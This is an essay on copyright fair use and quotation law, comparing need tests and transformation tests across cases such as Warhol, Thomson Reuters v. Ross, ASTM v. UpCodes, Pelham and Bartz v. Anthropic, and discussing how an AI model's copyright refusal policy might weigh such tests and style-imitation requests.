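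Scholars disagree about how much of *Warhol* was new. Ochoa (2023) argues in *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use* that the decision unsettled the law. Shyamkrishna Balganesh and Peter Menell argued in *Misreading Campbell* (2023) that lower courts had come to treat almost any transformative use as fair, which Souter never intended. On their reading, transforming a source does not justify taking from it. The borrower still has to explain why they took this particular material, which 2 Live Crew could do and most satirists can't.

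Their reading fits the result in *Warhol*, where new meaning was not enough to justify the licence. But it goes a little further than Sotomayor did, because in her broad sense of justification, a distinct enough purpose can justify copying even if the user does not show a need for that particular source.

Jessica Silbey and Eva Subotnik argue in *What the Warhol Court Got Wrong* (2024) that the Court misunderstood the long-standing practice of drawing and painting from reference photographs. If an artist consults a photograph to get a jawline right, the resulting picture isn't automatically an adaptation that the photographer controls. If it isn't an adaptation, the artist doesn't need to justify using the photograph.

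This is a good objection to applying a need test too early. An artist who learns the shape of a face from a photograph has taken a fact, which the definition of need excludes because it covers only protected material. But *Orange Prince* is a poor example of that practice because it keeps so much of the photograph. A model asked for an original portrait of Prince is closer to that artist, since it may have learned what he looked like from thousands of photographs without reproducing any of them.

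### Copying because it was easier

After *Warhol*, a need argument was unsurprising in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the first American appeal about copying to train an AI system. The judges' reasoning on need applies to outputs as well as training.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judicial opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a competing search engine that would answer plain-language questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, Ross bought about 25,000 memos from a contractor, each containing a legal question and several passages that answered it well or badly. The memo writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes. They did so because the headnotes were "an easy way" to frame questions, according to a document from the record that Circuit Judge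 Montgomery-Reeves (2026) quotes in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*.

Judge Stephanos Bibas heard the case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. He compared headnotes, questions and opinions one by one, and concluded that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 headnotes. Ross's best precedents on fair use were about software. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a company had copied Sega's game code to study it and make compatible games. The Ninth Circuit allowed this because disassembling the code was the only way to reach the unprotected ideas inside, which is strict need or very close to it.

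In February 2025 Bibas declined to apply the software cases. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* explains that he found copying the headnotes was not "reasonably necessary" to achieve Ross's purpose. The law in the headnotes was also in the opinions, which anyone could read.

Kang (2025), in *Amicus Brief of Abraham Kang in Supp of ROSS*, objected that Bibas had misread the doctrine. Kang argued that the software cases don't depend on necessity and favour any copying done to reach unprotected elements, as long as the final product doesn't encroach on the protected ones. On this reading, Ross would qualify because its users never saw a headnote.

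*Sega* is hard to reconcile with this, since the Ninth Circuit relied so heavily on there being no other means of access. *Sony v. Connectix* (2000) helps Kang somewhat. Sony complained that engineers had copied its PlayStation software repeatedly when a less convenient method would have involved fewer copies. The Ninth Circuit said that the method had to be necessary, but not the number of times the engineers used it, and it saw no reason to make them waste effort. So even in the software cases, the judges relaxed the requirement once the basic need was shown.

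The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, heard Ross's appeal on 11 June 2026. Ross's lawyer opened by citing the court's two-month-old decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, according to the transcript (Third Circuit, 2026). Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that he also denied that fair use requires strict necessity.

UpCodes runs a website of building codes. Some codes incorporate technical standards in which a private body, ASTM, claims copyright, and UpCodes republished those standards word for word. The Third Circuit thought this was probably fair because UpCodes was telling people what the law is. The need here was about as strong as it can be, since a builder who has to comply with a standard can't use a different one instead, and a paraphrase isn't enough. Ross had no comparable need for the headnotes, and Sterne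 Kessler said the decision could both help and hurt Ross.

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute an ordinary copyright case in which Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose to compete directly.

The court did rely on need in two places (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Under the first factor, Ross again invoked the software cases. The court answered that Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free judicial opinions, but used headnotes because that was faster. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Under the third factor, Ross argued that its share was tiny because it had used only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The judges instead asked whether Ross had taken more than necessary, and decided that it had.

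Bibas had found that the third factor favored Ross because no headnote reached the public. The two courts reached the same overall result, so their disagreement didn't change the outcome for Ross, but it could matter a great deal to a company whose model copies material internally and shows users none of it.

Ross lost mainly because it was building a replacement for Westlaw, and need was still only a supporting argument. The court also described Ross's use as "minimally transformative, at best". The judges did not have to choose between strict and reasonable need, because Ross had ten million free substitutes available and failed both tests. Their remark about ease does rule out usefulness alone as proof of need. It resembles the WTO's answer to Korea in a dispute over imported beef, that a substitute may be reasonably available even if it takes more work. In November 2026 Ross asked the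 full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

### The wording of the quotation rules

American law has no separate rule for quotation, but most other countries have one. Those rules usually limit a quotation to what its purpose calls for.

- **Berne Convention, article 10(1).** This treaty binds more than 180 countries. It permits quotation from works already lawfully available to the public, provided that the quotations are compatible with fair practice and "their extent does not exceed that justified by the purpose".
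- **EU Directive 2001/29, article 5(3)(d).** Member states may permit quotation "for purposes such as criticism or review". The work must already be lawfully available, the user must name the source and author unless this is impossible, and the use must accord with fair practice and go only "to the extent required by the specific purpose".
- **UK Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, section 30(1ZA).** Parliament added this in 2014. It permits quotation "for criticism or review or otherwise" from a work available to the public. The use must be fair dealing, with acknowledgement where possible, and the extent must be "no more than is required by the specific purpose for which it is used".

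All three limit how much can be taken according to the purpose, but none requires the user to show that a different work wouldn't have served it. The student writing about one line of verse is safe under all three because the purpose is specific and the student takes only one line. The teacher who wants six protected lines for the lesson on line breaks could also qualify, even though that request failed both the strict and the reasonable need tests.

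"Justified" is a looser word than "required". Suppose a critic can just about make a point with two lines of a poem, but can make it much better with four. Four lines are easy to justify, but the EU and UK wording, read literally, would allow only two. A judge who thinks a critic's purpose includes persuading the reader could still easily allow four. Both texts refer to a "specific" purpose, so the critic must at least say what the point is, because a judge couldn't work out from "to discuss poetry" how many lines were enough.

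The permitted purposes also vary. Tanya Aplin and Lionel Bently argue in *Global Mandatory Fair Use* (2020) that the Berne article requires every member country to permit quotation for a wide range of purposes. The British phrase "or otherwise" is similarly open. A novelist who puts two lines of a song at the head of a chapter could be quoting the song without reviewing it.

### Dialogue with the source

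That novelist would be less certain to succeed in the EU, because of a long-running dispute over a sample about two seconds long. In 1997 the producers Moses Pelham and Martin Haas took a rhythm from "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the electronic group Kraftwerk, and looped it under a song by the rapper Sabrina Setlur. Two members of Kraftwerk sued, and the litigation has lasted decades.

The German courts first applied something close to a strict need test. The Federal Court of Justice held that the producers, Pelham and Haas, couldn't rely on the German defence of free use if they could have recreated the rhythm themselves. A producer of average skill could have done so in 1997, so they lost. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court set that judgment aside. It reasoned that sampling is part of how hip-hop works as an art form, so a re-recording isn't an equal substitute for the original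 sound. It also held that making artists recreate every sample, or depend on a licence the owner may refuse, gave too little weight to artistic freedom.

This case is the clearest test of strict need in a copyright dispute, and the standard failed because the courts disagreed about what counts as a substitute. The first court compared how the two rhythms would sound. The second also considered whether it matters to the people who make and hear this music that the sound comes from an actual record. Koons made much the same argument about the legs he took from a magazine.

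The case then went to the EU's Court of Justice, which decided *Pelham I* on 29 July 2019. The court held that even a very short sample copies part of a recording, unless the artist alters it beyond recognition by ear. It also held that Germany's free-use defence was broader than EU law allowed, which left quotation as the remaining defence. The court said that someone who quotes uses a work to illustrate an assertion, defend an opinion or allow an intellectual comparison with it, and must intend to enter into "dialogue" with the work. A sample can do this, but only if listeners can identify the quoted work. The Federal Court of Justice later found no quotation, because listeners had no reason to think the rhythm came from another work.

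Dialogue covers more than targeting in the American sense. A person can use a work to illustrate an assertion without criticising the work, so the lesson on line breaks could still qualify if the teacher discusses how the six lines work. The novelist's epigraph would depend on whether the chapter engages with the song. The bare request for song lyrics fails because the user hasn't asserted anything.

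The requirement ensures that the source isn't a random choice, because the user must engage with that particular work, but the requirement doesn't depend on whether another work would have served. The same dispute later produced a ruling on the separate exception for pastiche. Herman (2026), in *How much can one artist take from another*, expects the ruling to have effects across the arts.

European law is also more permissive toward satire than US law. In *Deckmyn* (2014), a member of a Flemish nationalist party had adapted the cover of a *Suske en Wiske* comic book to mock the mayor of Ghent and immigrants. The Court of Justice held that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it and express humour or mockery, but doesn't have to be about that work. The national court must still strike a fair balance between the parties, and the comic's owners had a legitimate interest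 in keeping their characters out of a discriminatory message. A song used only to mock a politician can therefore count as parody in the EU, whereas US law would treat it as satire and require a justification for using the song.

### A politician's old article

*Spiegel Online*, decided on the same day as *Pelham I*, shows how the amount limit works when the purpose seems to call for an entire text. In the 1980s, Volker Beck, a German Green politician, wrote an article about the criminal law on sexual offences against minors, which appeared in a book in 1988. He later disowned it and said that the publisher had distorted his meaning. In 2013, shortly before an election, his original manuscript turned up in an archive. Beck gave it to several newspapers to support his claim and posted both versions on his website, with a notice on each page rejecting the content. The news site Spiegel Online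 reported that the versions hardly differed in substance, and linked to full copies of both without the notices.

The Court of Justice accepted that a quotation can be a link to a separate file rather than text within the article. But the user must establish a direct and close connection between the quoted work and their own reflections, the quotation must be secondary to what the user is saying, and it must be no more extensive than necessary for its informatory purpose.

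That limit is strict on paper, and Spiegel Online could fairly claim to meet it. Its article said that an editor had not changed the central message of a text. Readers can't check that from extracts the journalist has chosen, because the journalist might have left out the passages that changed. The journalist needs the whole text because of the claim, much as a parodist needs a song because of the joke.

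The court then considered a related exception for reporting current events. It left the German judges to decide whether publishing both texts in full, without Beck's disavowals, was necessary to inform the public. It also held that a country can't require journalists to ask permission first whenever doing so is reasonably possible, because news often has to be published quickly. In April 2020 the German court decided for Spiegel Online under the reporting exception, after weighing press freedom against Beck's rights as an author.

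### How much need each rule demands

Some of these rules concern the choice of source, some the amount, and some both.

| Rule | Need for this source | Limit on the amount |
|---|---|---|
| *Campbell*, parody | Commenting on the source supplies it | Enough to make the source recognisable, then what is reasonable |
| *Campbell*, satire | A separate reason, which can be weaker if the market is safe | What is reasonable |
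| *Warhol* | Reasonable need, mainly where the purposes overlap | Not at issue |
| *Ross*, Third Circuit | More than convenience | No more than necessary |
| Berne quotation | None | What the purpose justifies |
| EU quotation | None, but the user must engage with the source | What the specific purpose requires |
| UK quotation | None | What the specific purpose requires |
| *Deckmyn*, parody | None | A fair balance |

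Courts rarely require strict need for the source. *Sega* comes closest among the American cases, and the German courts abandoned their strict test after the constitutional ruling. When American courts consider need at all, they usually require reasonable need, though "reasonably necessary" as judges use it is vaguer than a gap of 0.10 between two scores. The EU and UK quotation rules are worded strictly, but only about how much may be quoted.

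American courts also weigh need alongside other factors, so someone can need the exact words and still lose. In 1979 *The Nation* obtained an unpublished copy of President Gerald Ford's memoirs and ran an article quoting about 300 words of them, including his account of pardoning Richard Nixon. *Time*, which had agreed to pay for the first extracts, then cancelled. *The Nation*'s editor testified that a paraphrase couldn't convey how certain Ford sounded. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court quoted that testimony and held it against the magazine, because it showed that *The Nation* had taken the book's most valuable expression. Koons, by contrast, won even though he could have managed without the photograph.

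The quotation rules are more rigid. In the UK and the EU, a quotation that uses more than its purpose requires falls outside the exception, and one within that limit must also be fair. Need therefore strictly limits how much a user may quote there, but no rule in the table makes a user lose automatically because another source would have been adequate.

A company that wrote "decline whenever a substitute exists" into its refusal policy would therefore be stricter than any of these courts. It would refuse the teacher's use of the six lines, which European law would probably allow, and Koons's use, which an American court did allow. Under a policy closer to *Campbell*, the decision on the political satire would depend partly on why the user chose that song, and the model could ask.

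## Transformation tests and how they differ from need

A political satirist may have no good reason for using a particular well-known song, but still makes something new out of it. A transformation test counts that in the satirist's favor without requiring them to explain why they chose that song.

### Where the test came from

After the court of appeals disagreed with two of his fair-use decisions, Pierre Leval, a federal trial judge in New York, concluded that neither he nor other judges had been following a consistent theory. Leval (1990) proposed one in *Toward a Fair Use Standard*. He argued that copyright exists to encourage work that enriches the public, so a court should ask whether the borrowing serves that purpose. In his view, this depends mainly on whether the borrower uses the material "in a different manner or for a different purpose from the original". Criticising a work, proving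 a fact or exposing an author's character can qualify, while repackaging the original usually doesn't. The Supreme Court adopted the idea four years later in *Campbell*.

Need played a larger part in Leval's article than the word "transformative" suggests. One of his two decisions concerned a biography of J.D. Salinger that quoted the novelist's unpublished letters. Leval had found fair use because the biography as a whole was instructive, and in the article he admitted that this was partly a mistake. The biographer had quoted some dazzling passages because they made good reading, although he did not need them to make any of his points. Leval now thought that courts should judge each quotation separately.

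The other decision concerned a biography of L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, that quoted Hubbard to show he was a liar and a bigot. Leval argued that a biographer often can't make such points fairly without the subject's own words. Salinger's biographer had run into this problem when he rewrote his book without quotations. He described some of the young Salinger's letters as boastful, but a reviewer who had seen them called them self-deprecating. Without extracts, readers couldn't tell who was right.

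Leval also tied how much a user may take to the reason for taking it. A reason that justifies quoting a few sentences may not justify quoting a few pages. But a long study of a single sonnet might quote every line at different points without replacing the poem.

### New content, new meaning and new purpose

Later courts and writers have used "transformative" for at least three kinds of change, and a use can have one without the others.

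A use has new content if the result contains expression that the source lacks. A French translation of an English song has new content because it replaces every word, but it means roughly what the original means, and people listen to it for the same reasons.

A work can take on a new meaning without new content. In 1981 the artist Sherrie Levine exhibited her photographs of Walker Evans's famous Depression-era photographs. Hers looked almost identical to his, but many critics understood them as a comment on originality. It is harder to say that their purpose differs from that of Evans's prints, since people look at both on gallery walls.

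Google's image search gives photographs a new purpose without adding anything to them or changing their meaning. It shows small copies so that users can find the full-sized photographs, and few people would display a thumbnail in place of the original.

A court's choice between these versions of the test can decide a case. Warhol's portrait of Prince had new content and arguably new meaning, but the Warhol Foundation still lost over the magazine licence because the portrait and the photograph it was based on served much the same purpose in that use.

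### What each test has to look at

A transformation test depends on what the user did with the source, while a need test depends on whether the user had to use it. Suppose a teacher of ten-year-olds reasonably needs six protected lines for a handout because the only otherwise suitable free poem is full of Victorian vocabulary. On 1 January 2027, works published in 1931 enter the public domain in the United States, and one of them might be a plainer poem with equally good line breaks. The teacher would then no longer need the protected lines, even though the handout would be unchanged and just as transformative as before.

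A reader can often judge whether an output is transformative by comparing it with the original. Comparison works best when the test is whether the output adds new content. Judging new meaning takes interpretation, and judging new purpose may take evidence about how someone uses the output. None of these tests requires a search for substitutes, whereas judging need requires knowing what the user is trying to do, what else is available and how well it would serve.

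### Four combinations

The tests have different criteria, so a use can pass either one and fail the other. In the table below, a use counts as transformed if the result has new content. Each cell has a court case, and three cells also have one of the six requests.

| | Transformed | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" | The building standards in *ASTM v. UpCodes*; the student's line of verse |
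| Not needed | The training of Claude in *Bartz v. Anthropic*; the political satire | The pirated library in *Bartz*; the full lyrics with no reason given |

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Ross's training questions reworded some of Thomson Reuters's headnotes. The trial court still found no transformation because both companies offered a legal research tool, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Ross also couldn't show that it needed to use the headnotes.

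The tests agree about the parody and the pirated library. They come apart over the building standards and the training of Claude.

### Republishing building standards

ASTM earns about 70% of its revenue from selling technical standards. UpCodes put ten of them, all about steel and aluminium, on its website for free and without a licence. The International Building Code incorporates all ten, and Philadelphia has adopted that code as law.

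In *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), ASTM argued that UpCodes couldn't have transformed text it hadn't changed. Judge Restrepo rejected this, agreeing with other appeals courts that a use can be transformative "without altering or actually adding to the original work". He looked at what each organisation did with the text. ASTM publishes current best practice and had already updated nine of the ten standards. UpCodes kept the old versions online because the building code had incorporated those versions. It also arranged the standards under the codes that adopt them and asked readers to choose a jurisdiction first. Restrepo concluded that UpCodes was publishing the standards as law.

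Restrepo contrasted this with the Internet Archive, which had offered free digital copies of printed books. The Archive changed the medium, but people still used the books for the same purpose, reading.

The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* objects that a defendant can't make a use transformative just by claiming a lofty purpose. The objection has some merit, since an engineer might visit either website to check the same clause, and Restrepo conceded that the two audiences overlap. ASTM also sells a package called *ASTM Standards in Building Codes*. But the outdated versions support UpCodes, because someone looking for best practice has little use for a superseded standard. The court lacked the evidence to say whether the package served the same purpose as UpCodes's website. It was also ruling only on a preliminary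 injunction, so proof of lost sales could still change the result.

Need explains the UpCodes decision more simply than transformation does. The court said UpCodes can't tell people what the law is without copying it. That purpose is a little like "to have these lyrics", since publishing a text already includes copying it. The builder's purpose, complying with the code, is easier to defend because it can be stated without mentioning copying.

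The court was lenient about how much UpCodes could copy, however. The standard for steel pipe piles lets a pipe's wall be up to 12.5% thinner than its nominal thickness, and a non-mandatory table in the appendix lists the resulting minimums. ASTM argued that UpCodes hadn't justified copying the non-mandatory parts. A builder could probably get the same figures by multiplying the nominal thickness by 0.875, so a strict need test might exclude the table. The court required only that the copying be reasonable, and it thought the table helped people understand the binding rule.

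Calling an exact copy "transformed" stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. Courts probably accept this because fair-use precedent gives so much weight to whether a use is "transformative" that a use as well justified as this one would otherwise be at a disadvantage.

### Training on replaceable books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (N.D. Cal. 2025), three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to build a library and train Claude. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use and called it spectacularly transformative. Anthropic had used the books to map statistical relationships between fragments of text so that its models could write something new. Alsup compared this to a person reading the classics and then writing in a blend of their styles. The plaintiffs didn't allege that Claude had given users infringing copies, and Alsup said the case would be different if they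 had.

The judge also accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models on other books, or on no books at all, by spending more on staff writers to produce good examples, engineers to improve bad ones, and electricity for extra rounds of training. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), says that Anthropic "did not need any particular work".

Alsup wrote that fair use is near its "zenith" when only a specific work makes the new use possible. When the use is possible without that work, the borrower needs a particularly compelling justification. Anthropic's justification was the volume of text it needed. Training a model takes billions of words, and even a mixture made up mostly of other texts would have included hundreds of thousands of books. Alsup thought that using so many works was reasonably necessary, so using any one of them was about as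 reasonable as using any other.

This is the problem of the two interchangeable poems on a much larger scale. But the cases differ, because the two poems had no substitute that took less protected material. Anthropic could have paid people to write new text, so on the strict definition it didn't need the books.

What remains is mostly saved money and effort, and the Third Circuit told Ross a year later that ease doesn't justify copying. The decisions aren't flatly inconsistent, because Ross had free substitutes, whereas Anthropic would have had to commission an enormous amount of good prose. Alsup also distinguished the trial court's ruling in *Ross* because Ross's tool found existing opinions and didn't write anything. Neither court says how expensive a substitute has to be before avoiding it counts as more than convenience. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v.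 ROSS* (2026) argues that the Third Circuit got merger wrong. Merger is the rule that copyright doesn't protect expression when there are only a few ways to express an idea, so a kind of need matters before fair use comes up.

Within days, another judge of the Northern District of California disagreed with Alsup in *Kadrey v. Meta*, writing that harm to the market matters more than the purpose of the copying and criticising Alsup for dismissing that harm. Alsup had assumed that AI would produce an explosion of competing books, but considered this no different from teaching schoolchildren to write well.

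The pirated library failed both tests. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites and kept them even after deciding never to train on some of them. It could have bought the authors' books, and later did. Alsup doubted anyone could ever show that pirating a book they could have bought was reasonably necessary to a later fair use.

The judge did allow the company to scan printed books it had bought and discard the paper. He called this transformative as well, because the digital copies saved space and were searchable. "Transformative" is a poor guide to what is fair, since it now covers both a rap song and a scanned paperback.

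### Whether each test corrects the other

Taken alone, a transformation test can override the author's right over adaptations. American copyright law gives authors control of derivative works, which include translations, dramatisations, abridgments and any other form in which someone has "recast, transformed, or adapted" the original. If new content were enough, anyone could film a novel, since a film adds actors, music and sets. This reading has some historical support. In 1740 an English court said that a genuine abridgment might properly be called a new book, and Leval quotes that case as an early example of his principle. Congress has since given authors control over abridgments. Restrepo dealt with the overlap by saying that fair use requires more transformation than a derivative work does, but this leaves courts to decide how much more.

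A need test blocks many of these adaptations, because a studio that wants to make a film about a jealous husband can invent its own story. But it doesn't block all of them. Suppose a Finnish reader who knows no English wants to understand how a new English novel achieves its effects. No other novel will help, and a summary would lose what interests her, so she seems to need the whole book in Finnish. The translation also has new content on every page. It therefore passes both the need test and the new-content version of the transformation test, even though translation is one of the clearest examples of what the author is supposed to control. Only the purpose version of the transformation test blocks it, because people generally read a translation for the same reasons they would read the original.

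A strict need test makes the opposite mistake with collage. An artist who cuts up fifty magazine photographs could replace any one of them, so the test forbids using each photograph and therefore forbids the collage. A transformation test applies to the finished picture and usually allows it. Alsup's reasoning about training might help the artist too, since a collage of magazine culture needs many magazine photographs and one may be about as good as another. But he relied on the public never seeing the books, whereas anyone who looks at a collage sees the photographs.

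The answer is less clear for homage. A director who restages a famous scene from a film she loves doesn't, strictly speaking, need to copy it, because she could have praised the film in an interview. Her scene passes the content version of the transformation test because it has new actors and new footage. It might still fail the purpose version, because both scenes are meant to move a cinema audience.

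Sometimes both tests are too strict. Suppose someone wants four lines of a living poet's work for a condolence card. The use fails the transformation test because the lines are unaltered and would console the reader as the poet presumably intended. It fails the need test because plenty of older poems are nearly as consoling. Yet it's hard to see who would be worse off if a model supplied the lines. Each test corrects some of the other's mistakes, but not those they share, as in this case.

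### Rules that combine them

A company could require a use to pass both tests, or accept a use that passes either. It could also let a strong result on one test make up for a weak result on the other. *Warhol* works roughly like this, because a user whose purpose is close to the original's needs a better reason for copying.

One simple scale uses three numbers. Let D be how far the new purpose differs from the source's purpose, from 0 to 1. Let G be how much better the source serves the user than the best option that takes less protected material, measured with V, the score for how well an option serves a purpose. The model allows the use if

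D + G ≥ H,

where H depends on the likely harm to the rights holder. Say that H is 0 for no noticeable harm, 0.7 for moderate harm and 1.2 for serious harm.

Suppose the political satire scores 0.5 for D and 0.05 for G, because many other tunes would do. The total of 0.55 is enough if the satire harms nobody, but not if the harm is moderate. If the politician plays this song at every rally, G might rise to 0.4, and the total of 0.9 would outweigh moderate harm. A request for the full text of last week's novel, to read tonight, scores 0 for D and 1 for G. The total of 1 is less than the 1.2 needed to outweigh serious harm.

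The next table applies all three rules. "Both" and "either" use new content as the test of transformation, as in the earlier table.

| Use | Both | Either | Sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parody of the song | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Building standards, word for word | Refuse | Allow | Allow while the harm looks limited |
| Political satire, many tunes would do | Refuse | Allow | Allow only if the harm is slight |
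| Finnish translation of the whole novel | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Full text of last week's novel | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Four lines for a condolence card | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Full lyrics, no reason given | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Requiring both tests is too strict for the building standards. Switching to the purpose version would fix this, as it did in *UpCodes*, but the rule would then depend on how a court or a model described the purpose. Accepting either test is too permissive because it allows the use of whole novels.

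The sliding scale gives the best results here, though partly because its numbers were chosen with these cases in mind. The translation scores 1 for G and perhaps 0.1 for D, and the scale would allow it if D were 0.2. The scale also counts harm, an advantage unrelated to combining the tests. If the "either" rule also rejected any use likely to do serious harm, it would reject the translation and the novel too. It would still reject the condolence card unless it included a small allowance for short, harmless extracts, and it would allow more satire. A company might well prefer this version of the rule, because users could predict it more easily and the model wouldn't have to add up scores.

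Either way, the company has to decide what counts as harm. Leval points out that every fair use costs the rights holder the fee the user didn't pay, so if that fee counted, no use would be harmless. He would count only the harm done when the borrowed material substitutes for the original. The law also counts harm to the market for adaptations, which matters for the translation because novelists often sell translation rights.

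### What a model can judge from the conversation

New content is the easiest of these for a model to check. If the user has pasted in the source, the model can compare it with its draft line by line. OpenAI's policy has an exception for transforming text that users supply. The comparison is less reliable when the model has to rely on its training for the source, because it may reproduce a song's chorus without detecting the match.

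Purpose is harder to judge because a model usually has only the user's request, whereas the court in *UpCodes* had evidence about how the company arranged its website and which versions it displayed.

Judging need is harder still in most conversations, because it requires knowing the purpose and then comparing alternatives. Models do have one advantage over judges, since they can draw on many public-domain poems and suggest one immediately. But a model can't verify that the suggestion would suit this teacher's class, and a teacher who turns it down may have a good reason or may just prefer the protected poem.

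Need is much easier to judge when the request is about the source itself. If a student asks a model to quote and explain one line of a poem, no other poem would do, and the model can see this without searching for alternatives or guessing at the student's plans. Testing for new content works badly here because the quoted line has to stay as the poet wrote it. A model that used only that test would refuse to quote the line but agree to translate a whole novel, since the translation's wording would be new.

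## Requests to imitate a style or draw a character

A short story in the style of a living novelist passes the need test almost automatically. The test compares a use with alternatives that take less protected material, and on the usual view of copyright, new sentences about new characters take none. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta over the training of its language models, and the judge remarked that "style is not copyrightable", according to the US Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

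A company can still choose to ask why a user wants a particular novelist's style. That means treating a named person's style as if it were protected, and a story in nobody's style as using less protected material. Users would then have to give a justification that the law doesn't require, so the company needs a good reason for asking.

The law is less settled when an imitation follows one work closely. Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou advised the EU's Court of Justice that a style isn't always an unprotected idea. Someone who closely imitates a single work may borrow stylistic elements that are themselves original, "especially when combined", as Eleonora Rosati reports in IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche*. A painter who reproduces the palette, brushwork and lighting of one picture therefore runs more legal risk than one who works in another artist's general style.

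### Why a company might restrict imitation anyway

The main worry is competition. A skilled human imitator may need months to write a novel in another novelist's style, while a model can write a rough draft far faster for anyone who asks. If enough of these drafts go on sale, the novelist may lose readers to books that copy none of her sentences.

A separate complaint is that someone who searches for an artist such as Kelly McKernan may find an AI imitation and think the artist made it. Clear labels would prevent much of this confusion, so it is a weak reason to refuse a request to imitate a style.

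Many authors also object that nobody asked for their consent. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) supports this objection, arguing that a person who learns from a book only reads it, while an AI system has to copy it. But this argument is about training, so it applies equally when the model uses what it learned to draft a tax letter, and it gives no special reason to refuse to write a story.

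But artists have always learned by imitating each other. Emiliou says they have borrowed from past work "since the dawn of time". A rule requiring artists to justify imitation would have applied to nearly every beginner. Nobody owns a school or genre, either. Picasso and Braque painted such similar Cubist pictures around 1911 that many viewers can't tell them apart, and nobody could say whose consent a request for "a Cubist guitar" would require.

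These objections are stronger against a rule about style in general than against one about named living people. Nobody owns Cubism, but a request that names a living novelist is plainly about her, and the question is then whether the imitations harm her.

### Imitations that readers preferred

Chakrabarty and his co-authors tested whether AI imitations are good enough to compete. They asked 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing for excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. The writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen. For 30 living authors, the researchers also bought the complete works and fine-tuned (further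 trained) a separate GPT-4o on each author's books.

Readers saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose between them. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. Together they made 10,920 choices. In the table below, an odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI excerpt.

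| | Experts, closeness to the author's style | Experts, quality | General readers, closeness to the author's style | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model given instructions only | 0.16 | 0.13 | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| Model fine-tuned on the author | 8.16 | 1.87 | 16.65 | 5.42 |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference, though the odds ratios make their new preference look stronger than the percentages do. Experts picked the fine-tuned model's excerpt about 74% of the time where the odds ratio was 8.16, and about 58% of the time where it was 1.87. General readers preferred the quality of its excerpts about 70% of the time.

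The researchers found no passages in the fine-tuned excerpts that repeated the training books word for word, so a filter for copied text would probably have missed these excerpts. An AI detector flagged 97% of the excerpts from models given only instructions, but 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, compared with $25,000 for one of the human writers, though somebody still has to edit the raw text into a book.

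This is good evidence that a model can replace a human imitator, but weaker evidence of harm to the imitated author. No reader had to choose between an imitation of Atwood and a new book by Atwood, and readers weren't told who wrote each passage, whereas people buying a novel often care whose name is on the cover. Each fine-tuned model also wrote only one excerpt, so the reversal is based on 30 short passages. The results for models given only instructions, which are closest to what a chatbot user would get, come from models released in 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

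Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest allowing developers to train general models on copyrighted books if the models refuse to produce "non-parodic imitations" of individual authors. This is a kind of need test, because parodists need to imitate the author they mock, and the proposal treats everyone else as if they had no such need. But the models would also have to refuse a student studying Atwood's narration who asks how she might narrate a scene, even though that student needs Atwood just as much as a parodist does.

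### Market dilution

The legal version of the competition argument is called market dilution. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set it out in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (June 2025). He reasoned that training on copyrighted books could harm the market for those books even if no output infringes, because people could use the model to produce a flood of competing books. He wrote that "indirect substitution is still substitution", as when someone buys a romance novel written by AI instead of one written by a person.

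A human imitator usually produces one book at a time, so courts have rarely had to worry about this kind of harm. Chhabria thought a technology that can produce millions of books was different. He reasoned that a model trained only on public-domain books could write romances too, so the harm that counts is the extra harm from training on copyrighted books.

Meta won anyway, because the authors had barely raised the argument. They offered no evidence of how far AI-generated books compete with theirs, how many sales they might lose, or how much difference training on copyrighted books made. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales just after the release of Llama 3.

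Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) objects that a dilution test would count nearly every competing book as a harm, although *Campbell* limited the relevant harm to market substitution. It adds that public libraries might fail such a test, and that isolating the effect of one company's model on an author's sales would be almost impossible.

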